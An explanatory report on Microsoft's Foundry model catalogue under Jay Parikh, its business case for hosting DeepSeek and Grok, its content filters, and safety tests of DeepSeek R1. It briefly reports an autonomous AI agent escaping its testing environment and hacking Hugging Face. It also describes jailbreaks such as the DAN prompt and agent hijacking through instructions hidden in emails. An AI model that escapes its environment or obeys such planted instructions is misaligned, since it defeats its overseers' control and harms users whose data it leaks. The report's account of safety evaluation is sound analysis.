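# Jay Parikh and Microsoft's Hosting of DeepSeek and Grok

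## Who is Jay Parikh, and what does Microsoft's Foundry sell?

Jay Parikh is the Microsoft executive who runs CoreAI, the engineering group that builds the company's AI platform and developer tools. The platform, Microsoft Foundry, is a cloud service where businesses choose, test and run AI models. For most of 2025 it was called Azure AI Foundry, after Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but Foundry also sells models from OpenAI's competitors. Microsoft added R1, from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, in January 2025, and the Grok models, from Elon Musk's company xAI, that May.

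### Parikh and CoreAI

Parikh's background is in large-scale infrastructure rather than AI research. He was Facebook's global head of engineering and infrastructure, according to the biography accompanying *GitHub Universe 2026* (Parikh, 2026), and for more than a decade led the teams that built and ran the company's data centres, servers, undersea cables and software. Facebook grew from 300 million users to more than 3 billion in that time. He had earlier held leadership roles at the internet companies Akamai and Ning, and later became chief executive of a cloud security startup, which NBC Connecticut identifies as Lacework. He joined Microsoft's senior leadership team in October 2024, according to the consultancy SAMexpert, and for about three months had no division of this kind to run.

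That changed on 13 January 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the new group in a memo to staff. Nadella (2025), in *Introducing CoreAI*, argued that AI would change every layer of the software used to build applications, and that applications would become agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. Microsoft would build a platform and developer tools on top of Azure's infrastructure, and Nadella named three products: Azure AI Foundry, the code-hosting site GitHub, and the code editor VS Code. CoreAI was to build all of this as one stack for Microsoft's own product teams and outside customers. The group would also develop GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so that the platform's builders would have a demanding user within the group.

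To staff the group, Nadella merged Microsoft's developer division, its AI Platform team and several teams from the office of the chief technology officer, including the one working on AI supercomputers. Four executives and their teams moved under Parikh: Eric Boyd, Jason Taylor, Julia Liuson and Tim Bozarth. The wider cloud business stayed with Scott Guthrie. Nadella did not name any model maker in the memo, not even OpenAI, or say whose models Foundry should carry.

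### How a customer uses Foundry

A customer begins in the catalogue, where they can filter models by maker, industry or ability. A leaderboard compares some of the models on standard tests. Each model has a model card, a catalogue page that lists its abilities, limits, licence and any safety findings.

Next, the customer deploys the model in one of two ways. In a serverless deployment, Microsoft runs the model on machines it manages, and the customer's application sends prompts and receives answers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Microsoft charges for the text that goes in and out, usually by the token, a unit about the size of a short word. With managed compute, the customer rents dedicated virtual machines that run a copy of the model, and pays for machine time whether or not anyone is using it.

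The second route suits open-weight models such as R1, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. Microsoft could therefore run R1 on Azure without sending customers' prompts to DeepSeek's servers, so it could treat the R1 in its catalogue and DeepSeek's consumer app as separate security problems.

Microsoft sells some models directly and bills for them through Azure's ordinary meters. Partners sell their models through Azure Marketplace and set the price and licence terms themselves.

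Microsoft's pages give different sizes for the catalogue. Microsoft offered over 1,800 models in January 2025, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek’s R1 Available Via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*. The company put the number at over 1,900 in May, when Grok arrived, and still used that figure in its technical documentation in June 2026. But a Microsoft product page from November 2026 advertises more than 11,000 models, as did a Chinese-language version of the page, Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry 模型*, a year earlier.

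Microsoft has therefore had two counts in use at the same time, and the catalogue did not grow sixfold during 2026. Those pages break down neither count. The most likely explanation for the gap is Hugging Face, where developers share enormous numbers of open models. The documentation with the smaller total includes only "hundreds" of Hugging Face models, and a broader count could easily supply the other nine thousand. If so, the headline figure measures how many models Microsoft lists, not how many it has examined.

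### Which models Microsoft evaluates

The catalogue has two classes of model. Microsoft hosts, bills for and supports the first class, models "sold directly by Azure" (also called Direct from Azure models), under its own product terms. This class includes all of OpenAI's models on Azure, and Microsoft also lists models from DeepSeek and xAI in it. The second class, models from "partners and community", makes up the great majority of the catalogue.

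Microsoft takes responsibility for safety testing only in the first class, the direct models. In the April 2026 version of its transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations, Microsoft states that it has evaluated these models against its Responsible AI standards. It states that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and gives Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face as examples. Microsoft makes the same distinction in softer terms in its June 2026 catalogue documentation, where it writes that providers typically validate partner and community models themselves.

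Microsoft's evaluation covers DeepSeek's models and Grok but not Claude, because the evaluation comes with Microsoft's own product terms and Claude is sold under Anthropic's. This may surprise buyers who rank AI companies by their reputation for caution, since Anthropic made its name on safety research. The difference doesn't depend on whose hardware runs the model. Claude became generally available on Azure hardware in June 2026, and customers pay for it through their Azure bill, but Microsoft specifies that Anthropic operates the model, processes the data and guarantees the service.

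It is less clear how much can be inferred from the word "evaluated." Microsoft writes in one version of its documentation that the direct models are subject to internal review based on its Responsible AI standards. In another, it lists "adherence" to those standards as a characteristic of the class. A model can fail a review, but "adherence" implies that it passed. The first wording is safer to rely on, given that Microsoft went on to sell Grok after its own tests had found the model less safe than others.

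Microsoft announced at launch that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including security reviews and automated tests of its behaviour. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find harmful or insecure behaviour before someone else does. One common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. A well-known example tells the model to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who has no rules.

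Customers are responsible for this work with partner and community models, and Microsoft advises them to test the direct models too. Microsoft says Foundry's testing tool uses a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write attacks on the customer's application, and a second GPT-4o model to grade the answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content and for weakness to jailbreaks. The customer can use the grades to calculate a defect rate, which is the share of answers that exceed a chosen severity level.

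Microsoft checked the automatic grader against human graders, using 500 English texts for each kind of harm as well as sets of images. The two often gave similar results on sexual and self-harm content but agreed less on violence and hate, partly because their guidelines had diverged. Each text was a single exchange, so the check shows little about how well the grader handles long conversations, in which a user can gradually overcome a model's refusals. Microsoft recommends that people review the results.

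### One prompt through the default filter

Testing happens before anyone uses a model. Once the model is in use, a second safeguard, a filter called Azure AI Content Safety, checks both prompts and answers. Microsoft runs the filter separately from the model.

Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on R1, using a serverless deployment with the default settings. When a user types a question, classifiers (small models trained to sort text) check it before R1 receives it. They grade it as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default is to block anything graded medium or high. Another classifier looks for signs of a jailbreak.

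If the question passes, R1 writes its answer, and the filter grades that answer in the same four categories before the user sees it. Two more checks look for known copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and for code copied from public repositories. The application can then receive the answer with labels showing the severity in each category and whether the filter blocked anything. Microsoft estimates that the filter adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs.

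The filter catches only what its categories describe. A slanted account of Chinese politics, or original code with a security hole, would fit none of the four harm categories and could get through. In a long conversation, the harm checks on the user's side cover only the latest message.

Customers can change a good deal of this:

| Check | Default | What a customer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | On for prompts and answers; blocks medium and high | Any customer may move the threshold; switching off requires Microsoft's approval |
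| Jailbreak detection | On for prompts | Any customer may switch it off |
| Detection of instructions hidden in documents | Off | Any customer may switch it on |
| Copyrighted text and public code | On for answers | Any customer may switch it off |

A customer can set the threshold to "high" without asking anyone, which lets medium-severity content through. The labels are also easy to confuse. In its overview of guardrails, the newer name for these settings, Microsoft mistakenly calls the low threshold the "least restrictive". It is the most restrictive, because a filter that starts blocking at low severity blocks the most content.

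Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who may switch off the harm filters. In its June 2026 guardrails overview, Microsoft reserves this option for approved customers on all direct models, which would include DeepSeek's and Grok. But in its catalogue documentation from the same month, Microsoft describes a toggle that turns filtering off for a single serverless deployment, and doesn't mention approval. Microsoft likewise promised "opt-out options for flexibility" when it announced the launch of R1 in January 2025. The overview is probably the better guide to the current rule, because it addresses direct models by name. The toggle may be left over from an earlier system or apply only to partners' models. If so, early R1 customers could turn the filter off more easily than customers can now.

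Customers can also end up without the filter by accident. On managed compute, nothing screens the text unless the customer connects Azure AI Content Safety and pays for it. The catalogue documentation warns that serverless deployments also go unfiltered if the customer calls the model through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one. And if a customer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's, so a company could set strict limits on its R1 deployment and then lose them by building an agent on top with looser ones.

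### Who announced the models, and who chose them

Asha Sharma, not Parikh, announced the launch of DeepSeek R1, as Thurrott reported. Sharma was then Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI Platform. Nadella had moved AI Platform into CoreAI earlier that month, so Sharma's team was almost certainly part of Parikh's group by then. Nadella did not list Sharma among the four executives reporting to Parikh, which suggests that Sharma was at least one level below them.

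Press reports credit Nadella with pushing to host both DeepSeek and Grok. If they are right, the choice of those two models came from above Parikh, and CoreAI's job was to get them onto the platform and keep them running. Parikh is responsible for Foundry on the organisation chart, but that is weak evidence that he chose its models. It is weaker still for R1, because CoreAI was only weeks old when Foundry added it.

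Parikh still leads the group. His post for GitHub's conference in late October 2026 gives his title as executive vice president of CoreAI, and the biography beside it lists GitHub among his teams. Many of the roles around him have changed. In his memo, Nadella had told Parikh to work closely with five senior colleagues, including Rajesh Jha, Charlie Bell and Mustafa Suleyman. The Next Web has since reported Jha's retirement, a new role without staff for Bell, and a narrower role for Suleyman. Sharma left the AI platform to become chief executive of Microsoft Gaming. By October 2026, Microsoft listed Tina Schuchman as corporate vice president for Foundry.

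## Why does Microsoft sell its rivals' models?

Parikh set out a business case in March 2025, two months after taking over CoreAI. He was speaking at a Microsoft all-hands meeting, beside Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Information paraphrased the speech rather than quoting it. As reported, the argument has four steps:

1. Efficient models from DeepSeek and from Microsoft's own research arm perform nearly as well as the leading models, at a fraction of the cost.
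2. Models, including OpenAI's, are therefore turning into commodities, goods that buyers choose mainly on price because one supplier's is about as good as another's.
3. This will make it easier for companies to build their own AI applications, so the market for such applications will grow.
4. Those companies will need tools, and Microsoft can profit by selling them.

Parikh concluded that Microsoft should redouble its efforts to sell those tools.

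Strictly, this is an argument for selling tools. It supports stocking rivals' models only if customers who go to another cloud for a cheaper model end up buying their tools there too, which seems plausible. Models and tools are complements, like printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that earns its money from tools and computing power should therefore welcome cheap models, whoever makes them. But Microsoft also had a stake in models staying expensive. It had backed OpenAI with some $13 billion, according to *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI’s* (Day, 2025).

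### The price gap in January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, the reasoning model R1 competed with, according to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*. OpenAI's price was about 27 times as high. A company whose application generated 50 million output tokens a month would have paid OpenAI $3,000 or DeepSeek about $110.

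These are historical prices and may have changed since. DeepSeek's price was for its own service, and Microsoft had not yet announced a price for the model on Azure. The comparison also leaves out the charge for input, and two models can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same answer.

Nadella responded to the fall in prices by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who observed in 1865 that better technology had led people to use more coal, not less. Nadella predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" in the same way. If every o1 customer had switched to R1 at those prices, they would have needed to generate 27 times as much text for total spending on models to recover. Sales of tools could start growing well before that, so the argument works better for a platform than for a company that earns its money from its models.

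### Parikh's later case for choice

In interviews later in 2025, Parikh emphasized the differences between models more. In Analyse Podcast's *Raise Your Level of AI Ambition*, recorded in Singapore, he told startups that one part of a product may need a big closed model because nothing else can do the job. For another part, he said, an open model may be good enough and "much cheaper and faster", and the startup can train it further. He advised them to design products so that each part could run on a different model.

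In an interview with Matthew Berman at Microsoft's Ignite conference that November, Parikh described a similar pattern among large companies. According to an unofficial transcript, *Microsoft's Vertical AI Strategy* (2025), he said new applications often start on a large, expensive model. As use grows, these companies move work to a smaller model, usually an open one that they have fine-tuned or trained to imitate a larger one. For customers who don't know which model to pick, Microsoft sells a model router, which chooses one based on whether they care most about cost, speed or quality.

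He said all this was part of a strategy that CoreAI had presented at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025. Besides the tools and platform in Nadella's memo, the strategy included security built in from the start and the option to run applications on local devices as well as in the cloud.

Berman also asked how customers should think about open and closed models, mentioned the leading Chinese ones, and asked whether security or safety was a consideration. Parikh replied that developers didn't want Microsoft to be "dogmatic" and that customers had different jobs to do. He didn't mention Chinese models or safety in that answer, although Microsoft had been selling R1 through Foundry for ten months.

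Parikh didn't expect one model to do everything "anytime soon", but he said that if some models got so far ahead that they became the default, Microsoft would have to rethink how people build applications.

In a May 2026 post on India, Parikh moved the emphasis further from the models. According to telecomlive's *Microsoft’s CoreAI EVP Jay Parikh*, he argued that the next stage of AI would depend on who can deploy models at scale with trust, and not only on who makes the most powerful ones. The summary's headline drops the "only", which makes the claim much bolder.

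The March 2025 speech and the interviews are somewhat in tension. If models are nearly interchangeable, a customer needs only the cheapest and has no use for most of a catalogue of thousands. Choice is valuable if models differ, but then they aren't commodities. The two positions are consistent if models are interchangeable for routine work but differ on hard tasks. Parikh probably thinks this, and the evidence from 2026 supports this view best.

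### What Sharma and Nadella added

When Sharma announced R1, she argued that Foundry was convenient because developers could compare models quickly, using built-in tests, and switch between them. Her argument holds whether or not models are becoming commodities.

Nadella's case is more strategic. In December 2024, before R1 came out, he was already asking why he should spend a lot on model capability when "the network effects are all on the app layer". He developed the idea on an earnings call on 29 July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). He argued that companies should keep the "harness", the software that manages a model's memory, context and actions, separate from the model. Then they can swap any model for another, use cheap ones for routine work and save the strongest for the rest.

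His best example was a Microsoft security system in which a small in-house model handles 90% of the tasks. The hardest 10% still require a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Nadella said the combination performed as well as Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost.

Nadella also argued that relying on one model is risky. Soon after an autonomous OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, he said that a company might need a second model to repair the damage done by the first, and that "you can't be subject to the refusals of one model". Fortune (2026) found his warning notable given Microsoft's earlier exclusive partnership with OpenAI.

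He has a point, because a security team cleaning up after an attack may find that a cautious model refuses to examine the malicious code. But customers can switch just as easily when a model was right to refuse. If a platform sells some models that are less cautious than others, easy switching makes the most cautious models' refusals less effective, and preventing misuse depends more on safeguards outside the model, such as Azure's content filter.

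Microsoft now often chooses which model to use in its own products. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, 90% of queries to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, used an automatic mode that sends tasks to different models. Nadella said this made models compete for every prompt and kept customers from being locked in to one model.

### Depending less on OpenAI

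Early press reports gave another motive. Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened their partnership in January 2025. OpenAI could use other companies' clouds if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity, although Azure kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. In March 2025, Bloomberg's Day reported that Microsoft was testing its own models in Copilot, and cited a report by The Information that the company had also tried models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI there. A spokesperson said only that Microsoft used "a mix of models" and was continuing its "deep partnership" with OpenAI. The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company had other models "to make sure that there's choice."

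Microsoft offered its rivals' models to Foundry's customers before it used them in its own office software. Customers had been able to run R1 on Foundry for months by the summer of 2025, when Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for models to improve Copilot. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna later told The Information, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

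Microsoft became more open about its aims in 2026. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) says a revised agreement left the company free to compete directly with OpenAI. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) covers a July report that Microsoft was replacing both companies' models with its own to cut costs. In August, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*.

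Selling models such as DeepSeek and Grok makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI as a supplier, but it doesn't reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in signed contracts not yet counted as revenue, or roughly $280 billion.

### Do customers treat models as commodities?

Microsoft's earnings calls offer some support for the strategy. In January 2026 Nadella said that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry. In July he reported that the number of customers building with models from several providers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Foundry had 100,000 customers by then, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

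Microsoft didn't say how many customers were using several providers after that fivefold growth. If the January figure was the starting point, the total would be about 7,500, or 7.5% of Foundry's customers. The real number is probably higher, because the January figure covers only one pair of makers. But half of Foundry's customers could be using several providers in July only if 10,000 already were in January. Early growth was also easier because Microsoft had added Claude 4.5 only the quarter before.

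The figures don't show customers replacing expensive models with cheap open ones, either. Nadella's example in July was the clothing company Levi Strauss, which combines closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When he listed model makers in the catalogue, he included xAI but not DeepSeek.

The market in late 2026 is the main evidence against the second step of Parikh's argument. The strongest models are still closed and come from a few laboratories, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. That lag hardly matters for sorting invoices, but it matters a lot for difficult programming, so customers pay more to use the strongest models for that work.

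Data from Vercel, a company that routes requests between applications and model makers, gives an idea of how much. Chizari (2026), in *Why a Microsoft Partner likes what it sees in Microsoft Foundry*, cites its figures for June 2026:

| Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 29% | under 4% |
| Anthropic's models | 32% | 61% |

On average, customers paid around 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones. People don't pay such a large premium for a commodity. The evidence is second-hand and comes from one gateway rather than Foundry, and Chizari runs a consultancy that has chosen Claude as its main platform. But the gap is too large for those weaknesses to explain.

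So Parikh was about half right. Cheap models do a large share of the work, but customers spend most of their money on expensive ones. His conclusion still holds up fairly well, because customers who need both kinds have more reason to want a platform that sells both. He told Berman that a single model becoming the default would call for a rethink, and that has not happened.

By November 2026 Microsoft had a version of the argument that doesn't depend on models being cheap. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) says that every organisation can now get the same frontier models, so a business has to stand out by how it uses them.

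### Microsoft's own models in the catalogue

Microsoft also competes with the companies whose models it sells. Its own model family is called MAI, after Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman. At Build in June 2026, the company presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind preference tests and matched Opus 4.6 on coding, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026).

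Microsoft released seven more of its own models on 17 November and marketed them against its partners' models. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. The same day, Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of GPT-6.2 Sol on Foundry, so its comparison used an OpenAI model that was already one version old.

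Microsoft has conflicts of interest that are unusual for a shop selling its own brand beside others. It holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and booked a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026. It also knows more about its suppliers than a shop ordinarily would. In October Suleyman told staff that a new in-house model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training computation. The comparison drew on confidential technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's.

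Parikh's own group, CoreAI, both runs the catalogue and helps to make some of the products in it. He told Berman that CoreAI and the MAI team worked largely as "one team", and that people close to GitHub Copilot and the developer tools did much of the work on models for programming.

Bias would be easiest to introduce in the router, and hardest for a customer to notice there. Microsoft has a financial reason to favour its cheaper models in its own products, and Hood told investors in July that using a wider range of models was an opportunity to improve margins. The incentive is weaker on Foundry, because Azure earns money from running whichever model the customer picks, and promoting Microsoft's own models too heavily would give customers a reason to leave.

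None of this shows that Microsoft has tilted the choice towards MAI, but its neutrality is limited in another way. tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn’t competing with its own AI partners* sums up Nadella's advice as building the agent layer on Microsoft and treating the model as a replaceable part. A customer who follows that advice can drop OpenAI fairly easily, but may find it much harder to drop Microsoft, which sells the harnesses.

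## What did Microsoft's safety tests of DeepSeek R1 find, and what did it change?

Microsoft added R1 to Foundry on 29 January 2025, little more than a week after DeepSeek released it. The Verge reported that Nadella and the senior leadership team had pushed engineers to test and deploy the model in about ten days; its report doesn't mention Parikh. In the launch announcement, Sharma said R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", but Microsoft gave no results. Customers couldn't tell how many attacks the testers had tried, how often those attacks had succeeded, or how R1 compared with other models in the catalogue.

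Microsoft's announcement that R1 had undergone rigorous tests did not strictly rule out a poor result. Microsoft later acknowledged that R1 had done worse than other models.

### The distillation allegation

At the time of the launch, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to train its models on the output of OpenAI's. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains another model to imitate the answers. The second model gains much of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is hard to prevent because the developer needs only ordinary API access. Nadella had called it "impossible to control" in December and joked that it was "kind of like piracy".

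Microsoft did not object to distillation itself. In the R1 announcement, it promised customers distilled versions of R1 that would run on Copilot+ PCs, its line of computers for local AI. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows distillation, so the dispute with OpenAI was about permission.

The Verge reported an investigation into the allegation but no finding. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show how safe R1 is, because a model that learns from another model's answers to maths problems can become good at maths without learning which requests to refuse.

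### The warning on the model card

Microsoft's catalogue page for R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, is much less reassuring than the launch announcement. Microsoft states there that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", resulting in a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft recommends using its content filter with R1 and advises customers to test their own finished applications.

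Microsoft uses "aligned" here more narrowly than AI researchers often do, when they mean that a system pursues the goals its designers intended. It says R1 "appears to have undergone less refinement" of the kind that makes a model's behaviour safer and more appropriate, so DeepSeek seems to have done less safety training than other developers. The word "appears" suggests that Microsoft inferred this from R1's behaviour, without direct knowledge of how DeepSeek trained it. Microsoft isn't alleging that R1 has hidden goals or was sabotaged.

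R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an application can show or hide that reasoning. Microsoft also warns in the card that the reasoning may contain more harmful content than the answer, and suggests hiding it in a finished product. If someone asks how to make a poison, for example, R1 might work through the chemistry in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. An application that displays the reasoning would still show the user the chemistry.

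Microsoft includes no test scores with either warning. The warnings are also easy to miss because the card puts them under "Out of scope use cases" and "Safety techniques". Under "Safety evaluations" and "Known limitations", where readers would expect them, the card has only a notice that the provider has not supplied the information.

Microsoft last updated the card in December 2025, but the substance of the warning is at least six months older. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, posted on 6 June 2025, Moneypenny (2025) wrote that researchers had found R1-0528, an updated version of R1, scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak tests, "in line with DeepSeek-R1". That was about four months after R1's launch, and Microsoft may have published the finding earlier.

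The card for the update, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, repeats both warnings but still calls the model R1, so someone probably copied the text from the original card. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V3.1*, last updated in September 2025, repeats the "less aligned" warning with the new model's name. It leaves out the advice about visible reasoning, although V3.1 also has a mode in which it reasons before answering.

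### What Microsoft changed in MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft also made its own version of R1, MAI-DS-R1, and sold it alongside the original. The Microsoft AI team built it, not Parikh's CoreAI. R1 censored its answers to some questions in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The team wanted MAI-DS-R1 to answer those questions and to be less likely to produce harmful content.

The team used post-training, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, the training material included 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset, Tulu 3 SFT, and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed on topics with reported biases. The team ran both sets of questions through R1 to generate the reasoning and answers used in training. Microsoft doesn't explain on the card how it got usable answers to questions that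 R1 tended to censor.

To test for censorship, the team used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had censored. It compared R1 and MAI-DS-R1 with R1-1776, a version that the AI search company Perplexity had already post-trained:

| Measure | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored answers | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Answer satisfaction, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

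The two modified versions removed almost all the censorship, but Microsoft's gave more relevant answers. In its written summary, Microsoft mistakenly states that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3% of the samples. The satisfaction score measures relevance, not accuracy, so a model could score well on questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square and still get facts wrong or give a slanted account. Microsoft also built the multilingual training examples itself and chose topics with reported biases, so the test may have been close to the model's training data.

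For harmful content, the team used 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which the model produced the harmful behaviour. In final answers it fell from 0.441 for R1 to 0.209 for MAI-DS-R1, or from about 141 prompts to 67. Microsoft reports only rates for each kind of harm, but they correspond to these numbers of harmful answers:

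| Kind of request | Prompts | R1 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 80 | 60 | 21 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 17 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 20 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 |

More than half of the improvement came from copyright, where the model stopped reproducing protected text for 39 of the prompts. Reproducing that text could expose a company to lawsuits, which is a different kind of danger from helping someone build a weapon. Without the copyright prompts, the attack success rate still fell substantially, from 34% to 19%. The gain on cybercrime was much weaker. MAI-DS-R1 complied with 20 of the 52 requests, down from 27, and that drop could be partly chance.

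R1-1776 did slightly worse than the original R1 on this test, with harmful answers to about 154 prompts. Removing political censorship therefore didn't make R1 safer in other ways, so the gains in MAI-DS-R1 probably came from the separate safety examples.

The team graded R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and the results partly support the warning on R1's card. On chemical and biological threats, R1 produced harmful content in its reasoning for 21 of the 42 prompts, compared with 15 in its answers. On illegal activities, the numbers were 17 and 10. On cybercrime, harmful content was more common in the answers (27) than in the reasoning (20). Hiding R1's reasoning is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the harmful content in the answers.

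MAI-DS-R1 showed little sign of the loss of capability that safety training can cause. It scored 0.870 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 0.867 for R1. The two tied on a set of competition maths problems, and Microsoft's version did better on some programming tests.

Microsoft compared three versions of R1 and no models from other families, so the results can't show how much less safe R1 was than, say, GPT-4o. Its model card describes no jailbreak attacks, although low jailbreak scores were one of the two problems in Microsoft's own warning about R1. Microsoft also reports no tests of long conversations, insecure code or agents that use tools. It warns that MAI-DS-R1 may still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and that the original model's limitations remain, "including security considerations".

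### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation that covered some of what Microsoft left out. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 alongside four American models. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

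CAISI also tested agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the leading American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

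CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it isn't a disinterested judge. But Microsoft's warning to customers was consistent with CAISI's findings, even though Microsoft was making money from these models at the time. The 94% can't be compared directly with R1's 44% on HarmBench, because the prompts and model versions were different. It does, however, suggest that a test without jailbreaks understates what a determined attacker could get from R1.

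CAISI tested the models without Azure's filter. A customer who keeps the filter on should see fewer harmful answers, but neither CAISI's nor Microsoft's results show how many fewer.

### Brad Smith's Senate testimony

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. His written testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), listed DeepSeek, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, among the companies whose models applications could build on. At the hearing, he told senators that Microsoft didn't let its employees use the DeepSeek app and didn't carry it in its app store. Alper reported for Reuters that Smith's reasons were "data going back to China" and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda.

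Microsoft bans its employees from using the DeepSeek app but sells the model behind it, R1, on Azure. Hosting R1 there addresses the first concern about the app, which is that DeepSeek stores its user data in China. *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* (Shibu, 2025) explains that companies in China must share data with officials on request. DeepSeek doesn't receive prompts sent to R1 on Azure.

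Hosting the model doesn't address the second concern, political slant, because that slant is in its parameters, which are the same wherever it runs. Microsoft's test found that the original R1 gave uncensored answers to only 30.7% of the prompts on censored topics. Azure's filter also has no category for propaganda.

Smith answered this by telling the senators that Microsoft had analysed DeepSeek's model and managed to "change the code in the model" to remove "harmful side effects". He didn't specify a version in the remarks that Shibu quotes, and Microsoft was selling more than one. So although he seemed to mean that Microsoft had fixed the model it was selling, it's unclear which version he meant.

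He was most likely describing MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft had released that April. The description fits because Microsoft had altered the model itself, targeting both censorship and harmful content. "Code" is a loose word for what Microsoft changed, since post-training changes a model's parameters, not its program code. The content filter is a worse match because it sits outside the model and doesn't change it.

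The model card for the original R1 describes only DeepSeek's training, mentions no changes by Microsoft, and still warns that the model is less aligned than others. Microsoft could have altered its hosted copy without saying so on the card, but it would be odd to leave a safety improvement out of the safety section.

If this reading is right, Smith's statement was true of MAI-DS-R1 but could easily mislead people about "DeepSeek-R1", which customers still got from the catalogue with the side effects. Even for MAI-DS-R1, "remove" was too strong, because the model still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the HarmBench prompts. A month after the hearing, Microsoft added R1-0528, which had safety scores similar to the original R1's.

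### DeepSeek's later models and Copilot Cowork

Microsoft kept adding DeepSeek models to Foundry, where V3.2 and a variant called V3.2-Speciale entered public preview on 15 December 2025, according to a February update by Microsoft (2026). Speciale can't call tools because DeepSeek tuned it purely for reasoning, so it can't do many of the agent tasks in which hijacking is dangerous.

By March 2026 customers could also run V3.2 on Foundry through Fireworks, a company that specialises in running open models quickly. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros 'Cowork' Feature for Copilot, AI Updates* (2026) adds that they could import their own fine-tuned versions of V3.1. Fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, so the safety findings on Microsoft's card for V3.1 may not hold for those versions.

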